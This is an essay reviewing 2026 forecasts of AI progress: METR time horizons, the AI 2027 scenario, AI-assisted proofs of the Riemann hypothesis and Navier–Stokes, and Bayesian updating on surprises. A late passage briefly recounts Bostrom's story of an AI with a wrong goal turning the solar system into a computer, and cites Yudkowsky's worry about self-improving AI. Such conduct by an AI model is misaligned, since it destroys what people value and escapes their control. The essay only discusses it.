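Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting for years and now works at METR, made a detailed set of forecasts on 14 January 2026. Her best-known one concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. (LEAP used the stricter version with an 80% success rate, which always gives a shorter time.)

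The record time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and two doublings would give about 19 hours by December. The recent trend seemed faster, so Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She reported that the next model, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but she did not take this number literally because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her stronger evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten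 more months. Her new guess for the end of the year was a time horizon of more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Adding longer tasks and removing faulty ones at the start of the year had already raised its estimate of how fast models were improving. By November it had added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, but that these skills are getting harder to measure.

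It is not yet clear which of Cotra's forecasts was closer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's original graph at four months, faster than the long-run trend Cotra started from. At that rate, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would grow to about 39 hours in a year, near the top of the range she gave in January. Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would grow to about 68 hours by the end of December, between her two forecasts.

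METR's new tasks make both forecasts harder to check. Cotra's guess of more than 100 hours was for tasks like the old ones. If the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, the same model will have a shorter time horizon on them.

Cotra also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. The record was 154 in January. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 166. Two newer models have since overtaken it, so Cotra's forecast will probably be close.

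Her revenue forecast will probably be too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, and the first two had reached $100 billion by July. She also underestimated revenue a year earlier, when she forecast about $17 billion for 2025, but she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She still came third in AI Digest's survey.

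### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the story, compared how fast various quantities changed with how fast they change in the story in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted one, so a change predicted to take ten months took about 15. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%.

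The percentage depends on how they average. They grouped similar predictions and then averaged the groups. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the February figure was already 75%. They also found that most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions were on schedule.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the measures on which progress was slowest. The scenario has scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

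For time horizons, the grade depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 66% as fast as the original graph showed, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

*AI 2027* describes the single course of events its authors thought most likely. Their median dates were later, as Todd points out, because they thought events were more likely to run far behind the scenario than equally far ahead of it. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace therefore means their median forecasts were off by less than those figures suggest. If progress stayed at 65%, the scenario's final part, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029 instead of in 2027.

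In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than in the scenario. Nine months later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that the speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario. He based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR attributed only part of the speed-up to AI, so its figure does not measure the same thing as the scenario's.

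The *AI 2027* scenario looks much too fast when compared with real work instead of benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks forecast in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as those at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. Estimates based on METR's graph were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Real work is messier than test problems, so a forecast that is right about METR's tasks can still be wrong about what AI can do in an office.

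Other tests from November 2026 support Naam's point. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the six, which included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

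### Claims by company leaders

Several heads of AI companies made dated claims that did not come true. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by September 2026 and counted four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
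- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The only hit was the gold medal at the Olympiad.

Todd is less critical of the leaders and thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. In his view, a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done well. He and the website can both be right, because the website counts a prediction as missed if it has not come true by the deadline, while Todd's rule allows up to three times as long. By its own description, the website also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

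Some of the largest claims are still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic made a similar prediction for early 2027. The Redwood Research essay *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that a probability of about 6%, under the essay's own definition. In August 2025 Musk endorsed a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

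The LEAP experts expected much less. On average they gave 23% to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. They were forecasting how the panel would describe the world in 2030, although people often read the 23% as the chance that such a world will exist. The institute changed the wording of *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the difference.

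### Where forecasters expected little change

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he found none. People also expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so this forecast was much closer than those for FrontierMath.

Forecasters expected concern about AI to grow faster than it did. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast was about three times too high. A few respondents expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's top problem, and some of them thought job losses would alarm the public.

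LEAP's experts also expect only gradual changes in employment. They predict that white-collar jobs in the US will grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. They expect people with up to a year's experience to remain at about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023. It is too early to score either forecast.

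Predicting that little will change is often easy, which is why the "no change" rule did so well in the 2022 tournament. But the forecasters who predicted little change in employment were rejecting a real alternative, Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so the forecasters have so far been right only about its beginning.

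### Could the choice of questions explain the pattern?

The choice of questions partly explains why forecasts appeared too low. About half the questions in AI Digest's survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, because the organisers wanted to track the kind of progress that *AI 2027* describes. In the earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasts were too low only for benchmarks. They were slightly too high for economic indicators, though Prieto found that this could be chance. A review based mostly on benchmark questions will therefore tend to suggest that people underestimate AI.

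The timing of a review also affects which errors it can find. When Todd wrote in October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, because the actual score or revenue might have passed it, but it could not yet have proved too high. Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by December may turn out to be an overestimate, but he could not yet count it as a miss. A review in January 2027 will probably find a few more forecasts that were too optimistic.

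The choice of questions cannot explain all of the errors. LEAP's experts answered the FrontierMath question before anyone knew the result, and in 2026 AI passed the score they had forecast for 2030, so their forecast was too low whatever happens by then. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is not a benchmark, and even the optimistic ones in AI Digest's survey expected only about half of what AI companies earned. Companies tried especially hard to improve on SWE-bench, yet both that survey and *AI 2027* forecast higher scores than AI achieved.

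The choice of questions also affects which group looks most accurate. Whoever expects the most progress will look accurate on questions where progress was fast, whether or not they understand the subject better. If the 2022 tournament had asked only about climate technology, the superforecasters would have looked more accurate than the domain experts.

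## Did anyone foresee the mathematical proofs of 2026?

Very few people are on record as having foreseen them. In 2026 AI systems solved two of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, along with many other well-known problems. Nearly every recorded forecast had put such results years or decades later. Forecasters brought their dates forward as the results came in, but a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, they still expected it in about 2035.

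### Six months of results

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture: how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart? | An OpenAI model disproved the limit that Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture: does passing a certain test guarantee that a polynomial formula can run backwards? | Anthropic's Claude found a case where it does not |
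| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem: can the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid break down? | An OpenAI system proved that they can |
| 6 October | Hundreds of open problems | OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once |
| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis: is there a firm limit on how irregular the prime numbers are? | One of the manuscripts proved that there is |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis: is that limit as tight as mathematicians believe? | A mathematician working with Claude proved that it is |

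Many mathematicians considered the unit distance result the most significant AI had produced up to then, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers used related techniques to solve further problems within days, and that OpenAI announced ten more advances on 1 August.

In 2025, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that no AI system had ever told mathematicians something interesting that they did not already know. After the Jacobian result, he told Fortune (2026), "It is a big day". His earlier remark described what AI had done so far and was not a forecast, so the later results do not make it wrong.

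The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed grows without limit, in a finite time. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that its agents found the proof in about 88 hours and needed another 17 for the Lean version.

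That result stands, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The announcement does not settle the prize money. The Clay Mathematics Institute set the problems in 2000 (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026), and Todd wrote in October that formal validation could take several years.

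Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) puts OpenAI's October release at 722 manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta that the quasi-Riemann proof was the most significant thing AI had done in mathematics, "by quite a margin".

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* has an independent chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime. The number of primes up to *n* would then be close to a predictable total, with a random error of about √*n*. The hypothesis is that the error for the real primes is never much larger than this.

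Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that all the "nontrivial zeros" of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. The October proof showed that they lie at most 3/8 away from it. This limits the error in counting primes up to *n* to roughly *n*^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly *n*^(1/2). For *n* = 10^16, those limits are about 10^14 and 10^8. But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker limit.

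Alpöge released the full proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had checked the proof with several programs. They also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and does not exploit a loophole in the software.

### What forecasters had expected

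| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | AI able to solve a problem of Millennium class by 2050 |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | The same by about 2054 |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | 60% that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 |
| 2025 | Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| Late 2025 | Metaculus users | Next Millennium problem solved, by anyone, in September 2031 |
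| Late 2025 | Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis solved in December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis solved in the 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis perhaps in 2050 |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters | 10% that another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year |
| November 2026 | Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis solved in 2035 |

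Todd takes the 2054 figure from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues described the task as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050. The forecast for AI to prove theorems that top journals would publish was 22 years, so researchers expected the most famous problems to take only five years longer than good ordinary research.

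If the 2024 survey described the task the same way, the predicted date moved about four years later between the two surveys. Meanwhile, AI was improving at mathematics, and in 2024 DeepMind's systems solved four of the six Olympiad problems. But the shift may not mean that researchers changed their minds, because Todd gives a median, while Grace and colleagues averaged curves fitted to each researcher's answers.

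The researchers' forecasts were further off than the dates suggest, because the surveys ask when a task could be completed within a year. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, so the task was feasible in this sense from about September 2025, less than a year after the 2024 survey.

The history of mathematics gave forecasters a reason to expect a long wait. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* finds that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, so half of those still open will remain open a century later. This gives any one conjecture a 0.7% chance of being solved in a given year, however long it has already been open. For six such problems, the chance that at least one is solved in a given year is about 4%, and the chance reaches 50% after about 17 years, which is 2041 if we count from the end of 2024. AI Impacts warns that biases probably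 distort the data, and the Millennium problems may be harder than the average conjecture. Still, this rule gives an earlier date than the researchers gave for AI, even though it does not account for AI.

The experts on the LEAP panel expected a shorter wait. LEAP (2025) put the question to 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year, but the experts probably gave the first year less, since they would have expected AI to improve over time. Navier–Stokes was resolved about one year after the survey.

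LEAP also asked about 2027 and 2030, as an interviewer mentions in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd's estimate for 2027 was 7%, which corresponds to a surprisal of 3.8 bits, and the event came 15 months before that deadline. He calls his estimate "woefully off" and explains that he had not expected AI to do so well so soon on FrontierMath, and that he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

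Forecasters on Metaculus were less surprised that AI solved the problem than that it happened so early. In late 2025, the 230 people who had answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance, which is a surprisal of only 1.4 bits. But on a related question, the middle half of the forecast for the next solution ran from October 2028 to February 2036, well after the actual solution in September 2026.

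One forecast may still prove about right. Metaculus' question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The Navier–Stokes proof will not count until a journal publishes it, and people may dispute whether the AI worked independently.

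Häggström traces the forecast of 2035 to a Metaculus question about when the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the forecast from just before the announcement and notes that it was still in the 2040s in July. He adds that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so people paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, but not close to 2026. The December 2059 figure in the table comes from a different question with only 21 forecasters, so the drop from 2059 to 2035 overstates how much any one group's forecast changed.

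### Who came closer

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". According to Häggström, Marcus had also criticised an OpenAI employee in September 2024 for "misleading" the public by suggesting an ambition to have AI solve the Riemann hypothesis.

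Schmidt was much closer than Marcus. But Todd gives no probability for Schmidt's forecast, so we cannot tell how much credit Schmidt deserves. The same is true of Marcus's dismissal. If "pure fantasy" meant a probability of 1%, the result had a surprisal of 6.6 bits for him, but if it meant 10%, the surprisal was only 3.3 bits.

One successful bold forecast is some evidence of skill. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a certain forecaster understands AI better than the crowd. He gives an event a 50% chance, the crowd gives it 7%, and it happens. The event was about seven times as likely under his forecast as under the crowd's, so we should now think there is about a 44% chance that he understands AI better.

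This calculation assumes that we chose the forecaster before we knew the result. If 20 people make bold claims and we look up only the one whose claim came true, we learn much less from the success. We also cannot use that success to distinguish a good forecaster from someone who always expects fast progress. For that, we would need the same person's predictions about things that did not happen, such as what the company leaders claimed would happen in 2025.

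A reader of Aaronson's blog who signs as "Fan of the Blog" has a better claim to foresight than most, because others can look up the reader's earlier messages. On the day of the announcement, this reader called the proof "very predictable", pointed to confident earlier messages on the same blog, and mentioned a bet with another reader that someone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027. The stake was a penny, so the bet does not show how confident either side was.

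On Manifold, the probability for *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* had stood at 31%, one of the higher forecasts on record. The probability for *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* had stood at 3%. Traders who bet against the second claim were right because the proof came from Anthropic, even if they had thought AI could never prove the hypothesis.

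### Should the surprise have worn off?

At a dinner in California on the evening of 19 November, someone asked Aaronson, a computer scientist, how long it would take AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested "several more years". He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and it was hard to know what else was possible, or how soon. He learned of Alpöge's proof the next morning.

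Aaronson did not predict the proof, but he had stopped ruling it out. He wrote his account after hearing the news, though within a day, so hindsight may have influenced it a little. His nine-year-old son told him that he wasn't even surprised at this point. Aaronson wondered whether only people who grew up when humans alone did mathematics find such things surprising.

Forecasters had good reasons to be less surprised in November than in May. In its account of the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI mentions a "step change" in the performance of its internal model. If one improvement in the models led to many of the results, a forecaster who learned of it in September should have expected more results.

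The October proof also weakened an argument for expecting a long wait. In March Tao had said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Quanta reports that the quasi-Riemann proof needed no new concepts, contrary to what mathematicians had long expected. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof was therefore the second kind of solution Tao described, and it showed that AI could find such connections.

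Alpöge needed less than six weeks. His timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about a method connected with the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and it ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of related functions. OpenAI had released hundreds of manuscripts on the same day as the announcement, and few people could have known which mattered most. So although the announcement was public, that does not mean that outsiders should have seen where it led.

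Evidence also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis would remain unsolved. In September OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems but announced a solution to only one. Observers could reasonably conclude that its best model had tried the hypothesis and failed. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had also argued in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical ability could stay "jagged", very strong on some problems and weak on others, for a long time.

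Forecasters could reasonably move their dates much earlier without expecting a proof at once. Metaculus users moved theirs from the 2040s in July to 2035 in November. According to Williams, after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That 10% covered every Millennium problem still open, so the Riemann proof had a surprisal of at least 3.3 bits for them. Tao's remark about 2050 is harder to explain, because he made it only about a month before the proof. But he was speculating in a recorded talk, so the remark shouldn't be read as a considered median.

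Most forecasts also imply that a proof in any given few weeks is unlikely. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast by Claude, posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, that gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At 0.05%, a proof has a surprisal of 11 bits. Yet if the chance of a proof were the same each year and the cumulative chance reached 50% in 2035, the chance within 40 days would be about 0.8%. Claude's forecast was therefore much too low even by the cautious standard of Metaculus. Its biggest mistake, as it admitted when shown the result, was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

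Even an optimist would have thought a proof unlikely in those 40 days. Someone who in November gave even odds of a proof within two years would have put the chance at about 4%. That person could have judged the trend well and still been surprised by the news on 20 November. The forecast of 2035 is a clearer error because it was off by about a decade.

### The warning sign named in advance

Hardly anyone except the blog reader and Aaronson's son disputes that the Riemann proof was surprising. The main disagreement is about its significance.

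Eliezer Yudkowsky made the strongest claim about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes him as calling the hypothesis "the singular math result" that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky compared the proof with a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not enriched enough for a weapon, but the same process could enrich it to weapons grade. He thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything that people can test definitively, including making AI better at improving AI.

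Yudkowsky also pointed out that if AI companies try hundreds of problems and announce the ones they solve, the solved problems may be the ones that suit AI. An observer who picks a problem beforehand avoids this bias. Yudkowsky thinks people could reasonably have raised this objection about earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis.

The written record partly supports him. As an example of the warning, Häggström cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Häggström had meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as well, but when he checked it, he found it was about a different problem, P versus NP. Nick Bostrom did write about the Riemann hypothesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a story where an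 AI turns the solar system into a computer to prove it. But that story warns about giving an AI the wrong goal and does not propose the proof as a test of how advanced AI is.

Häggström's slip shows how easily people can misremember a warning sign as more clearly agreed than it was. If AI had solved P versus NP first, people could have quoted Alexander and called that the sign named in advance. AI is more likely to solve one of two or three famous problems early than to solve a single specified one. Still, the Riemann hypothesis is a much fairer test than a problem chosen from hundreds after the results are in.

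Naming a sign in advance shows that an expectation was sincere, but not that it was correct. Douglas Hofstadter had treated chess as a sign of general intelligence, but Deep Blue later won without being generally intelligent. Sutherland's remark has the same weakness, because he did not explain why an AI that proved the hypothesis would also be dangerous in other ways.

Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence the proof required may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. An AI that could solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. He considers Yudkowsky's view possible but thinks nobody knows whether it is right. Only evidence from other kinds of work could settle the question.

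Others have suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was just easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepted this but replied that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might also be "easier than expected". His reply is a reasonable warning, but it does not show that the two tasks are alike. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, while researchers often have to run expensive experiments to learn whether an AI algorithm works. Häggström sides with Soares, arguing that mathematics has much in common with AI research.

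### Move 37, human guidance and a proof nobody can read

Yates, a British mathematician, thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Commentators at first took Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, for a mistake, but it came to represent the program's ability to find ideas no human would have tried. Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the most difficult kind of thinking. He is judging the proof's significance, and his judgement could be right even if everyone had predicted the date.

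The comparison fits one step in the proof especially well. The argument links together many copies of an operation called a theta lift. To study the primes up to a number *X*, Claude suggested using √*X* copies, which would be 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge singles out this line, which he thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He already had two ideas in a simpler setting and had hoped that combining them would lead to something, but what Claude did with them amazed him.

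Alpöge had the two ideas, and he says he guided the work to the right situation before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Häggström likewise credits Alpöge's "judicious and patient prompting". This guidance makes the proof less impressive as the work of a machine alone, but the date is just as surprising, because most of the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were about when anyone would solve it, with or without AI.

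Human work also contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. According to Willison, Buckmaster and Alpöge made a breakthrough on 15 August after working on the problem for almost a year with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the drafts he and Alpöge put into its software. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. Whatever the answer, knowing that a problem can be solved makes it more attractive to attempt, and people who had heard the rumours had less reason to be surprised a week later.

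Other mathematicians hesitate because they cannot yet understand the Riemann proof. Aaronson thinks they will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Williams reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can tell whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. These doubts concern what mathematics has gained from the proof, and nobody raising them disputes that it is correct or that it came early.

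A proof written by a human could reduce its significance further. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a draft proof of more than 900 pages. Williams reports that Masullo wrote it without AI, while Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If the draft is right, mathematicians would soon have had a proof anyway, and one they could read. The forecast of 2035 would then have been too late even for a forecaster who expected nothing from AI.

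## How much should a surprise change a forecast, and how much does it?

Forecasters who see AI reach a milestone early have to decide which other milestones are now likely to come early. The size of the surprise is a poor guide, because a result should change a forecast only if it was more likely under one view of the future than under another. Some very surprising results were equally unlikely under every view.

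### Surprise and evidence

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to fast progress in AI and 70% to slow progress. They think a milestone has a 40% chance of happening this year if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%, so the milestone has a surprisal of 2.4 bits if it happens.

Fast progress contributed 12 points of that 19% and slow progress seven, so if the milestone happens, the chance of fast progress rises to 12/19, or about 63%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A quicker method is to multiply the odds of fast progress, 3 to 7, by four, because the milestone was four times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. The new odds are 12 to 7, or about 63%.

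Suppose an event had a 1% chance whether progress was fast or slow, such as a record benchmark score ending in two particular digits. Its surprisal is 6.6 bits, but the forecaster multiplies the odds by one, so the chance of fast progress stays at 30%. A much less surprising event can change the forecast more. If a milestone had a 90% chance under fast progress and 30% under slow progress, its overall chance was 48%. Its surprisal is only about one bit, but it raises the chance of fast progress to 56%.

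Surprisal limits how much an event can raise the probability of a view. In the first example, the chance of fast progress grew by a factor of 2.1, or 1.1 bits. This is the milestone's overall surprisal of 2.4 bits minus the 1.3 bits it would have had for someone already certain of fast progress. A view therefore gains probability only to the extent that it made the event less surprising. An event the forecaster thought 95% likely could not have raised the chance of fast progress from 30% to more than 32%.

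A very improbable event may also mean that the forecaster has left something out. Suppose they had assigned a 2% chance to their whole picture of AI being wrong, and that the 1% event would have a 50% chance if it was. After the event, the chance that the picture is wrong rises to about 50%. The event still doesn't favour fast progress over slow, but the forecaster should now be less confident in both.

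To forecast something else, the forecaster needs to know how it depends on the speed of progress. If general AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 under fast progress and a 20% chance under slow progress, the milestone raises the forecaster's overall probability from 38% to 58%.

### Why nobody should expect to be surprised in one direction

If the year ends without the milestone, the chance of fast progress should fall from 30% to 22%, and the chance of general AI by 2035 from 38% to 33%. The rise after a success is larger, but success is less likely, so the average of the two possible new forecasts for general AI, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the original 38%.

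A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect new evidence to raise their forecast on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to raise it. Similarly, results come out above a calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. Someone who says "I will probably be surprised by how fast AI moves" has not put everything they believe into their forecast.

The rule concerns the average change, so a forecast can still be much more likely to rise than to fall. Someone who is 90% sure of something may think there is a 93% chance that their forecast will rise to 96.4% and a 7% chance that it will drop to zero, because those outcomes still average 90%. So when Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that the odds of human-machine parity would triple within some two-month period, they were not necessarily contradicting themselves. But tripling the odds takes a forecast from 10% to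 25%, so a forecaster who starts at 10% cannot consistently give that change more than a 40% chance.

Forecasters can easily break the rule by reacting only to news, because an early success gets more coverage than a year without one. If they move their dates earlier after each success and leave them unchanged in between, their dates will end up too early, even if they judged every success correctly.

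### The argument from repeated surprise

Some people argue that forecasters keep being surprised by the speed of AI, so everyone should shorten every forecast. There is good support for the claim of repeated surprise in some subjects. Language models beat the forecasts for mathematics in 2022. In 2026, AI passed the FrontierMath score that LEAP experts had forecast for 2030, and hardly anyone expected that year's proofs. A forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction is not calibrated and ought to correct for it.

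However, the surprises that people remember are a biased sample, because the first milestones AI reaches tend to be the ones that arrive earlier than predicted. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to forecast when AI would reach milestones from a 2016 survey. By January 2022 AI had reached two of them, both earlier than the researchers had predicted. They had expected AI to beat human scores on Atari video games by 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind announced a program that could do so. The other milestone was poker, which came two years early. Yet the same researchers had expected AI to reach about four milestones by then. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't show that AI was ahead of their forecasts overall.

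Defenders of the argument can reply that some questions were chosen before anyone knew the answer. That is true of the questions about FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis, so selection cannot explain those errors. It is also true of AI Digest's survey for 2025, which had mixed results. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey's forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

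Surprises may also have a common cause, and they should then change a forecast less than independent surprises would. Suppose we give a 30% chance that a group's forecasts are too slow, so that 80% of results come earlier than its median forecast, and a 70% chance that the forecasts are unbiased, so that half do. If four independent results all come early, the chance that the forecasts are too slow rises to 74%. If one new model produced all four results, they count as a single result, and the chance rises only to 41%.

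This weakens the argument when someone counts five benchmarks or hundreds of manuscripts separately. But the early results of 2022 and those of 2026 came from different models, and forecasters had years to adjust in between. Companies kept increasing their spending throughout, so the two sets of results are not fully independent, but they count as much more than one surprise.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI has been slow in some fields. Forecasters in several studies expected too much of robotics and game-playing programs, and shortening every forecast would have made these errors worse. One reply is that AI will speed up robotics research once it is good enough at programming and science, so slow progress in robotics so far would be weak evidence about the 2030s. This is possible, but earlier forecasts give little reason to trust the assumed link between the fields.

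Levermore also tested uniform corrections to the 2016 survey's forecasts. The survey's score got worse whether he moved every forecast earlier or later, even though the researchers had predicted language milestones too late and robotics milestones too early.

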